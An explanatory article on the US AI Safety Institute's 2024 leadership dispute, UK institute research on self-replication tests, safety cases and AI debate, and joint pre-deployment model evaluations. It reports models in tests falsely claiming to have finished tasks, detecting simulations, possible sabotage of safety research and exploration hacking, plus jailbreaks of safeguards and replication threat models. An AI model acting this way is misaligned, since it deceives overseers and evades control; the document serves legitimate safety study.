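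The doubts about numbers are fair, because "staff members and scientists" could mean three people or thirty in an agency with about 3,400 employees. VentureBeat reported threats to resign but confirmed no resignations, and Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied to its request for comment when it published. The Commerce Department announced the appointment the following month without mentioning the dispute, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, welcomed the whole new team in the same release. A press release is poor evidence of what the scientists thought, but it shows that the threats had not stopped the appointment. It is not established whether anyone eventually left over the appointment.

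### The House committee's letter

Members of Congress had already raised a related concern, about the institute's plans to pay for outside research. Six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to Locascio on 14 December 2023. They included the Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren.

Part of their objection concerned money. VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*, citing Politico, reports that they criticised NIST for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competitive process for its planned grants. They were particularly concerned about a proposed partnership with RAND, which had also worked with the British taskforce. VentureBeat described RAND as tied to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism.

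The other part was about scientific quality. Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), quoted the members' view that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential". The members also thought the work had not been improved by answering criticism from subject experts, and they saw wide disagreement over the field's scope and definitions. They asked NIST to hold anyone it funded to the standards of other federal research, and requested a briefing. A NIST spokesperson, quoted in a news article reposted by AIPressRoom, confirmed that the letter had arrived and promised a response "through the appropriate channels".

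The members sent the letter about three months before VentureBeat's report about Christiano, and the passages that Foushee's office published mention neither him nor effective altruism, so the letter is not evidence of congressional opposition to his appointment. It does independently support one premise of the NIST scientists' reported complaint, because members of both parties thought that AI safety research had not yet earned the scientific standing that NIST's name would give it. But they proposed open competition and stricter review of the work, which would apply equally to a researcher with no interest in the long-run future.

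The letter's signatories also wrote that NIST should not rush at the expense of doing the work properly, and that good test suites for successive generations of language models could take years to develop. Biden's order, however, had set what Kaushik called "aggressive timelines". Rumman Chowdhury, who had recently been a research director at the British institute, told VentureBeat in February that the American one was an "unfunded mandate". Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10m for it only on the day of the March report. Because the institute had little money and time, hiring someone who already knew the field was an obvious way to start, even if that person also brought the field's weaknesses.

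### Would his views bias the measurements?

Christiano believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. When the department announced his appointment, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that people had called him a former "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. It cited a 2023 podcast interview in which he put the chance of doom at 50/50.

In written estimates from the same year, he was more precise about what he meant. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 20% chance that most humans would die in that period. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, so about half of the danger he saw came from other causes. He published the figures after people had misread numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He called them best guesses, precise to about half a significant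 figure, and wrote that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only his 15% estimate for a takeover by systems that humans themselves build had much to do with his day job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that one.

Most people would find these numbers alarming, but they also reflect Christiano's uncertainty. In the discussion that followed, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the risk was real and hard to fix, or confident of the opposite. He thought the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid a takeover. This gave him a strong motive to make testing work, and perhaps also a motive to see it as important.

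Such beliefs could distort a measurement in different ways at different stages of the work. A tester chooses which danger to look for, writes tasks, decides how hard to push the model to succeed at them, scores the results and judges what they mean. Someone who expects catastrophe might choose more exotic dangers, push harder for a worrying result and read an ambiguous score as a warning. Scoring leaves less room for opinion, especially if other people can repeat the test. A tester from a company with a product to sell might be tempted in the opposite direction, and nobody has proposed keeping such people out of evaluation work altogether.

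The main reply to the objection is that Christiano had little say over which dangers to focus on. Biden's order and the department's job description directed him to national security capabilities. People can worry about these risks without accepting longtermism, and experts from other fields can check the results. Kaushik's endorsement needs some qualification, because Christiano's training in mathematics and computer science prepared him to design tests of AI models rather than to judge how close an answer comes to a working weapon. For that he would need chemists, biologists and nuclear specialists, whose judgement would also limit his own.

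In March 2024 Christiano had not yet made any measurements for the institute, so the objection was a prediction that they would be biased. The tests he later helped to design are better evidence on that question than his forecasts. The objection was most plausible as a worry about priorities, since a head of AI safety from a different background might have asked for more work on discrimination or misinformation. Even so, Tabassi's risk framework and Reich's role with civil society gave those subjects advocates on the same executive team. Testing for risks that had not yet materialised was unfamiliar, and that would have troubled NIST scientists whoever held the post.

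### Did the hiring bypass the normal process?

The evidence for this claim is thin. It comes from one anonymous source, who alleged that the process was rushed and secret, and from VentureBeat's unattributed statement that Raimondo had made the choice herself. Kaushik replied on X that hiring someone quickly "should be celebrated not frowned upon", and that the order's deadlines required it.

A quick hire does not by itself show that anyone broke a rule, because federal agencies can lawfully hire specialists without the usual competition, much as the British institute did with approved exceptions. It is also unclear how rushed the process was, since the department announced the appointment more than a month after the leak and about five months after the institute was created. Colleagues often learn of a senior hire late, so a source who had only just heard about one might easily mistake ordinary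 confidentiality for secrecy.

Raimondo's alleged part in the appointment is more interesting because, as VentureBeat noted, the job was not a political one. Chowdhury had praised the decision to put the institute inside NIST because the agency's staff are government employees who do not depend on "the whims of whoever is in power". If Raimondo did pick the head of AI safety personally, that would weaken this protection, however good the choice, because a later secretary could do the same with a worse candidate. But cabinet secretaries commonly announce and approve senior appointments in their departments, and VentureBeat gave no details that would show whether she interfered or only approved the choice.

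The Commerce Department's announcement gave Christiano's qualifications and duties but did not explain how the department had selected him, so neither the accusation nor the defence can be checked. The department could have prevented much of the suspicion by publishing that information. In Britain, the Civil Service Commission publishes a list of senior exceptions, which helps to settle such questions.

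### Would he favour organisations he had founded?

VentureBeat did not report this accusation, although Christiano's career makes it the easiest of the three to state precisely. He had founded ARC, which built METR, and METR's work was close to what the institute intended to do. A head of AI safety could help such a group by steering contracts towards it or by adopting its methods as the government's own. The second would be harder to spot and could happen without any improper motive, because people tend to trust methods they know.

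The December letter shows that lawmakers already had a concern similar to the first, as they were suspicious of research money going to well-connected organisations without competition. Christiano had also had an overlap of this kind before, when he sat on the British taskforce's advisory board while ARC Evals was one of its partners.

There were some safeguards. METR had become independent of ARC before Christiano joined the government. According to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*, a set of automated checks on career records, the announcement of the split includes a statement that he declined to be a METR board member or adviser because of his job at the US institute. The announcement dates from September 2023, before the institute existed, so if this summary is accurate, METR must have added the explanation later. The arrangement is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

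His position at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is less clear. An undated ARC page lists him as executive director, president and one of three board members. That is unremarkable if the page describes the period before April 2024, but if he kept those posts while in government, he had a continuing duty to an organisation with an interest in his field. However, the institute's tests offered ARC less direct benefit than they offered METR.

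Christiano's exit from Anthropic's trust is the best-documented step he took to avoid a conflict of interest. Another trustee, RAND chief executive Jason Matheny, had left a few months earlier, in December 2023, to prevent conflicts with RAND's policy work. An explicit public recusal came only in September 2026, when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board while still a senior technical adviser at the American centre. The foundation said that in his government role he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The Commerce Department's 2024 announcement included no similar commitment about METR, ARC or Anthropic.

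## How did ideas from alignment research enter the UK institute's programme?

Three lines of research at the UK institute came at least partly from alignment researchers. Tests of whether a model could copy itself and pay for its own computing began at ARC Evals, a nonprofit that became one of the Taskforce's first partners. Alignment researchers adapted safety cases, an old tool of British engineering, for AI systems that might one day resist control. Geoffrey Irving brought debate to the institute, having proposed it at OpenAI in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

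### Tests of self-replication

In early 2023 Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, explained the group's plans at EA Global, a conference for effective altruists. She thought it should be somebody's job to examine each new model and decide whether it could cause a catastrophe. According to *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* (Barnes, 2023), a transcript of the talk, the threshold her group was testing was whether people could get a model, with further training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world.

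Barnes chose this threshold because many plausible routes to disaster involve a model crossing it. Someone might steal or leak a model's weights (its trained parameters), or a model might run unnoticed among a company's millions of customers. In either case, the model would be much harder to stop once it was copying itself. She acknowledged that the threshold did not cover every risk, since a model that was very bad at acting alone might still help someone build a biological weapon or nudge many users in one direction.

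Although ARC was an alignment organisation, this test had little to do with alignment. Barnes said that when her group tried to get models to do dangerous things, the models were safe because they could not do the tasks, not because they refused. She expected alignment to matter more once models became able to do them. She also hoped outside groups would write good standards early, persuade some companies to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them compulsory.

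Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), including Barnes and Christiano, published the group's method that December in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and divided it into four parts: making money, buying computing power, installing and improving itself on new machines, and changing strategy when a plan fails. They gave four agents, built from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, twelve tasks that ranged from finding a password in a set of files to tricking a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving away login details. Most of the tasks were meant to be easier than replicating and adapting in the real world, so an agent that failed them would almost certainly fail at that too.

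The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one run, an agent preparing a deceptive email researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. Human overseers intercepted anything that would have affected outsiders. They also rewrote the models' refusals so that the runs could continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from the threshold but would not say the same of the next generation of models. Better tools or further training might produce a much stronger agent from the same model. ARC's tests of GPT-4 before its release had a similar weakness, since ARC could not train the model further and never saw the final version.

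By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had made autonomous replication one of its test areas. It released RepliBench, its main public product on the subject, in the second quarter of 2025. The designers used a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the conditions it requires. They identified four abilities that replication requires and wrote 20 families of tests for them. The institute's *RepliBench* page lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. All the tests run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible.

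| Ability | Example of a test | Results in the second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud computing account, or pass an identity check | Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but all failed the identity check |
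| Replicating onto other computers | Install a working copy that can then copy itself again | Models struggled to set up robust copies from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system that controls a network of machines | Models struggled to keep their access |

The institute tested seven models, and none could do everything that replication requires. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 when tested on only the hardest versions. A task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

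In December 2025 the AI Security Institute compared models over a longer period, using 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Scores on the institute's other autonomy tests also rose. In late 2023 the best models almost never finished software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time.

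The rise is large, but a score of 60% does not mean that a model has a 60% chance of replicating. The tests measure simplified steps one at a time, whereas a model trying to replicate in real conditions would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute judged that current models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But some scores may be too low, because models in the earlier round sometimes claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on. The institute does not appear to have published newer RepliBench scores since the December report, although it may well still run the tests privately.

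The evidence that ARC's ideas shaped the institute's programme is strong, but the evidence of a link through people is weaker. ARC's tests and RepliBench both include setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing a model on a rented server, and in both, a model that fails at simpler tasks is judged unable to replicate. The institute also borrowed a method for estimating how long a cyber task a model can complete from METR, as ARC Evals was later named. ARC Evals was a partner of the institute and Christiano sat on its advisory board, but no public document names a person who brought the replication tests into the government team. The institute's researchers also changed what the tests covered. ARC had deliberately left the theft of weights out of its threshold so that the threshold would still be useful if a model had already leaked, while RepliBench includes obtaining the weights as one of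 its four abilities.

### Safety cases

A test score alone does not settle whether a model is safe to release. A safety case explains in writing why the score matters and what would follow if it were wrong. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* took its definition of the term from a Ministry of Defence standard. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries with dangerous equipment adopted them later.

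A safety case has three basic parts. Suppose a company must show that a new model will not copy itself across the internet:

- The claim is that the model, released in the way the company plans, cannot replicate without human help.
- The argument is that replication requires all four of the abilities in the table above, that the tests are easier than the real tasks, and that a model which fails at one ability therefore cannot do the whole.
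- The evidence is the model's repeated failure to keep a copy running, even after skilled testers gave it good tools and many attempts.

Writing the case out in this way shows critics which steps they could challenge. They might argue that the testers did not try hard enough, that the model underperformed on purpose, or that a human accomplice could supply the missing ability. The institute described RepliBench as evidence for this kind of case, which argues from a model's inability. In November 2024 it published a template for part of an inability case about cyberattacks. It called the template a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also have to cover matters such as the company's safety culture and staff training.

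An inability case stops working once models gain the ability. Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and colleagues had already considered possible replacements in *Safety Cases* (2024), published a month before Irving started at the institute. Krueger had recently been a research director at the Taskforce. The paper describes four arguments a developer can make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers have judged it safe.

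Irving's team adopted safety cases for much the same reason. In August 2024 the institute argued that capability tests were enough for existing models, because these lacked the abilities needed for severe risks such as an irreversible loss of control. It said more capable models would need other kinds of evidence, and developers' approaches differed too much for a single checklist. A safety case lets each developer argue from its own methods while keeping the whole argument open to inspection. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included something similar in their plans for more capable models.

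Nobody could write a full safety case for systems that did not yet exist, so the team wrote sketches. Each set out the argument and evidence that a particular safety method would need, and made assumptions where the science was missing. The team worked on them with Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and two leading AI companies that it did not name. The institute acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether future models would try to subvert safety measures at all, and about whether people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. It saw this disagreement as a reason to start, since a written argument gives both sides something specific to criticise.

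In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks setting out how they would measure and limit severe risks. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI*, a 2026 essay, that officials asked him to check the technical wording of those commitments in his first days at the institute. In early 2025 Hilton, Buhl and colleagues proposed a more immediate use of safety cases, to support the commitments, in a paper also called *Safety Cases*. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues noted that more than eleven frameworks existed by then, but that the risks were new and hard to pin down, and the companies still had to turn their plans into action.

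Irving started the Safety Case Team soon after he arrived, and at first spent about 80% of his time as a technical adviser on safety cases. The institute later split the team because different risks needed different work. Companies already had defences against misuse, so its researchers could concentrate on breaking them, but experts did not even agree on how plausible loss of control was. By May 2025 there were three teams, according to AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025), a job advertisement. One worked on safeguards against misuse, and another on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it. The third worked on alignment, with Irving leading its research. It was hiring experts in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, and still produced safety-case sketches.

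Irving had not expected to do this kind of research in government. When he left Google DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety work to advise on policy, because he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside the companies. In 2026 he called that belief "a bad take", because independent groups could do far more than he had realised and safety teams inside companies tended to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies.

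### Debate

Debate was the most distinctive idea the alignment team took from alignment research. It is meant for cases where the people grading a model's answers cannot tell good ones from bad ones, so training may teach the model to write, for example, convincing but subtly false scientific papers.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed their solution in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems receive a question, and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making short statements to support their own answer and expose faults in the other's. A human judge picks as the winner whichever gave the more true and useful information, so neither gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. The paper's central hypothesis is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training the systems to win will also train them to be honest.

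An example shows how a judge can settle a dispute without checking all the evidence. Suppose a company has 1,024 expense receipts and the judge wants to know the total, but has time to read only one receipt. The honest system says the total is £50,000, and the dishonest one says £50,100. The judge asks the dishonest system for separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. These must add up to £50,100, so at least one of them is wrong, and the honest system says which. The judge asks for that half to be split in the same way, and after ten rounds only one receipt is left. The dishonest system has had to claim that this receipt is for £180, but the judge reads it and sees that it is for £80.

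The judge has good grounds for rejecting a claim about all 1,024 receipts after reading only one and checking a few additions. The method also protects a true claim, because an opponent who challenged the correct total would end up pointing at a receipt that matched the claimed amount.

The paper's main theoretical result extends this to much harder problems. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose the judge can do only a modest amount of work, meaning an amount that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Alone, the judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one adviser supplies a written solution to check, the judge can also settle the problems in NP, such as large sudokus, whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle every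 problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

The proof is short. A typical PSPACE problem asks whether a statement of this form is true:

there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that, for every x₄ … φ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) holds.

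Each x can be true or false, and φ is a formula that anyone can check quickly once all the values are known. Checking the statement by brute force could mean trying all 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 100. In a debate, the system defending the statement chooses the "there is" values, its opponent chooses the "for every" values, and the judge checks φ once. The defender can win whatever the opponent chooses if the statement is true, and the opponent can do the same if it is false. Chess has the same structure, so two strong players can show a spectator that a position is winning without the spectator analysing every line.

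The theorem assumes debaters that always find the best move, which for the hardest of these problems would take an impossible amount of computation, and a judge who never makes a mistake in the final check. The 2018 paper included one small experiment, in which the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two competing systems chose which pixels to show it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This showed that the game could work, but recognising a digit is very different from judging a scientific argument.

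Later experiments with language models gave debate moderate support. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, up from 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges scored 76%, up from 48%. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone only on some tasks, most clearly when the debaters had read something the judge had not. Alignment researchers worry about a different case, in which the debaters reason better than the judge and extra facts might not be enough.

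### When nobody can find the false step

The receipts example works because the honest system can always identify which half is wrong. Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI before joining ARC, found with Christiano that this can fail. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) describes arguments with many plausible steps, in which at least one step is false but neither debater knows which.

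Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. Quick tests can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest system claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. One of these assertions must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that at this size. The honest system knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot point to the mistake.

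The judge then has no good rule to follow. Accepting every argument in which the opponent cannot find a false step would reward this trick, but rejecting every long argument whose opponent insists that there must be a mistake somewhere would throw out sound arguments too. In this example the honest system could show the judge the quick test, but many real questions have no such test.

Irving kept working on the theory after he moved to Google DeepMind. Under the original theorem, an honest debater could need an impossible amount of computation. He addressed this problem with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Their new rules let the honest side win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more, on problems that people could in principle solve step by step. The rules did not solve the problem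 of obfuscated arguments in general.

The same three researchers returned to that difficulty in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), when Irving was at the institute and his co-authors were at Google DeepMind. In their method, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

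In the factoring example, the estimator can assign a 99.9% probability to the assertion about each of the 1,000 ranges. The prover does not know where the factor is, so it cannot expect to gain by challenging any of these estimates. But if the judge treats them as independent, the chance that all 1,000 assertions are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the prover's conclusion that the number is prime. This simplified version of the procedure shows why the honest side no longer has to solve a problem that its opponent cannot solve either. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

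The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates should not greatly change the conclusion. The argument about 1,000 ranges is unstable, because raising each estimate from 99.9% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. The same argument would fail even for a prime number, so an honest prover would have to find a better argument. This is easy for primes, which have short certificates of primality that a judge can check. It is not known how many of the questions that matter in practice, such as whether an experiment was well designed, have stable arguments for their true answers. Where they do not, the protocol may leave the judge without an answer.

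### A safety case based on debate

In the same year the institute connected debate with its work on safety cases. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving and Benjamin Hilton, published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagined an AI system that does research inside an AI company and is capable enough to sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate, and the safety case argues that it will be honest enough to use. The argument has four claims, and each depends on something that nobody has yet shown:

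- The system has become good at the debate game. Training can fail to achieve this if the system deliberately avoids trying out the behaviour that training would reward, a problem known as exploration hacking.
- A system that is good at the game is mostly honest. This relies on theory such as the prover-estimator result, including its stability assumption, and on human judges whose mistakes do not all point in the same direction. If judges share a false belief, the winning strategy may be to agree with it.
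- The system will not become much less honest once it is in use. The company would have to keep training it on its real work, because new tasks may differ from those it saw before.
- The setting can tolerate some errors. A single false result in a long research programme may do little damage, but the argument would not cover a system that could cause a disaster with one action.

The paper presents these gaps as a list of research problems and does not claim that any existing system meets the conditions. For now, it is useful because it connects an abstract theorem to a decision that a company might face. It also shows how much of the problem lies outside the theorem, since even a perfect debate protocol would satisfy only part of the second claim.

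The institute has since studied the same danger by experiment. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how models that companies use internally might behave when helping with safety work. The tests are meant to show what a model would choose to do, which Barnes had expected to matter only once models were capable enough to be dangerous. They can reveal bad behaviour, but a model that behaves well may have recognised that it was in a simulation, so they cannot replace the missing parts of the safety case.

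### The Alignment Project

The institute had never relied on debate alone. In its August 2024 account of safety cases, it said it was unclear whether debate and similar methods could work for systems more capable than people. In 2026 Irving wrote that no single bet in alignment was all that likely to succeed, which was a good reason to fund many different ones. In May 2025 the alignment team was already advertising for a manager to help find, recommend and supervise outside research.

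The government launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with over £15m. According to its announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1m, Amazon Web Services offered up to £5m in computing credits, and private investors would be able to back companies working on alignment. The government asked for research on how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop systems that do.

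The first partners came from government, business and philanthropy, and included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. The advisory board's seven members were Buck Shlegeris, head of the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research; Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind; and five university researchers in computer science and psychology, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser helped to invent interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Debate is closely related to these proofs.

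OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy joined the fund in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI. A company the institute tests was thus helping to pay for research the institute oversees. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects and would only allow the fund to support more of those that had passed its review.

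More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and made awards to 60, about one applicant in thirteen. The UK government said the winners came from eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. The average was about £450,000 if the £27m was all grant money, but the total may include computing credits.

The three projects that the institute chose as examples show how far the programme had spread beyond the ideas Irving brought with him:

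- LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This has something in common with debate.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Among other things, they are studying how a system's behaviour changes depending on what its designers let it remember or forget.
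- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a method of training whose results researchers could predict more easily, which might make it possible to steer a model away from unsafe solutions.

Bengio's place on the advisory board raises an obvious question about how the fund chose LawZero. The institute wrote that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. It did not mention any role for the advisory board in those decisions or say how it had handled the overlap.

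The February announcement promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, however, the AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme as unlikely that year, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave totals of "over 60" projects and more than £27m awarded, which suggests the first round had used up the fund.

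## How far did the same ideas shape the US institute's tests?

Judging by what the US institute has published, these ideas shaped its tests only to a limited extent. Its first public tests, in late 2024, measured how well two new models could break into computers, answer biology questions and improve other AI systems. The American testers mostly used public benchmarks, and the clearest borrowing from METR was in the British half of this joint work. Later publications concentrated on misuse, the security of AI agents and Chinese models. None made alignment or loss of control its main subject, even before the Trump administration told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks".

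### Access to models before release

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced its first agreements with AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The parties also planned joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

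ARC Evals had worked in much the same way in early 2023, when it examined GPT-4 with OpenAI's permission. The agreements gave part of that role to a government body whose head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded ARC. NIST traced the agreements to President Biden's executive order and to leading developers' voluntary commitments to his administration. ARC's work may also have influenced them, but only NIST's explanation is supported by a public document.

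### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The UK and US institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They gave each company their findings before the release and published them a few weeks afterwards.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and the safeguards that should make a model refuse harmful requests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with models that were already public. They compared Sonnet with o1-preview, GPT-4o and the previous version of Sonnet, and added the upgraded Sonnet to this list when they tested o1.

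| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In most of these tests the model acted as an agent, using software tools to work on a task step by step until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the agent on practice tasks and fixed any problems with the instructions or the tools. Otherwise, a low score might only have meant that the testers had set the model up badly.

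The American cyber tests used Cybench, a benchmark by Stanford University researchers that draws its challenges from four professional hacking competitions. In each challenge, the contestant must exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. The testers gave o1 ten attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 of the 40, including three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read the records of the attempts and commented on how hard and realistic the challenges were.

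In biology, the American testers used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet did much worse than human experts in every category except reading data tables from research papers. When the testers gave it specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped test o1 on biology, where it performed about as well as the best comparison models. The British institute also tested biology but did not publish its results.

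Tests of AI development came closest to the concerns of ARC and METR. The US institute again used a public benchmark, MLAgentBench, whose tasks include classifying images, predicting house prices and making a language model run faster. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% meant matching the best human result. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted in the technical report on Sonnet that OpenAI's version of the benchmark inspired this scoring method.

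The British testers adapted just over half of their 14 task families from METR. Most of their estimates of how long the tasks would take a person also came from METR, which had timed human experts. In one METR task, the agent had to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal users' access keys. ARC Evals had set its agents a similar phishing task in 2023. The upgraded Sonnet completed the METR task in 20% of attempts and the older version in 50%, but the sample was too small for the difference to mean much.

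Both institutes also tried to get past Sonnet's safeguards and routinely succeeded. The American testers used publicly known tricks to try to make the model comply with HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that researchers at the Center for AI Safety helped to create. HarmBench was another contribution from a safety nonprofit, although it concerned people misusing a model rather than a model's own aims. The British testers judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined user.

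NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36% on the British apprentice-level cyber tasks, but the technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI 2024) gives 46%, level with the best comparison model. Scores from the two rounds of testing cannot safely be compared. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in the first round. A month later it was one of the comparison models for o1, but none of them scored above 49%. Either the testers did not run Sonnet on those tasks again or its score fell by at least eight points. The o1 they tested was also an early version that had trouble using tools, so they had to adapt their agents to it.

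The institutes acknowledged that they had little time and spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people for the same work, so the models might do better in practice. They wrote that nobody should read the results as a sign that a model was safe or appropriate to release.

In March 2024, NIST staff reportedly feared that Christiano's beliefs would compromise the institute's objectivity. The US half of these tests does little to support that fear. Anyone could rerun the public benchmarks, and the results were mostly unremarkable, with o1 largely on a par with the other models. However, the published accounts don't specify which tests Christiano designed himself, and an institute can also show bias in which tests it chooses not to publish.

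In the same months, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on widely used benchmarks of school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in fourteen languages. The teams knew that leading models already scored close to the maximum on some of these benchmarks. NIST explained that they cared more about learning to run tests together than about getting new results.

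### Guidance on misuse and tests of hijacking

On 15 January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the institute published the second draft of its guidance on misuse, and NIST (2025) invited comments until 15 March. US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) mainly addresses the companies that first develop a model. It sets seven objectives, from identifying how people might misuse the model to telling the public how the company manages the risk. The guidance is voluntary, without the compulsory rules that Barnes had hoped would follow.

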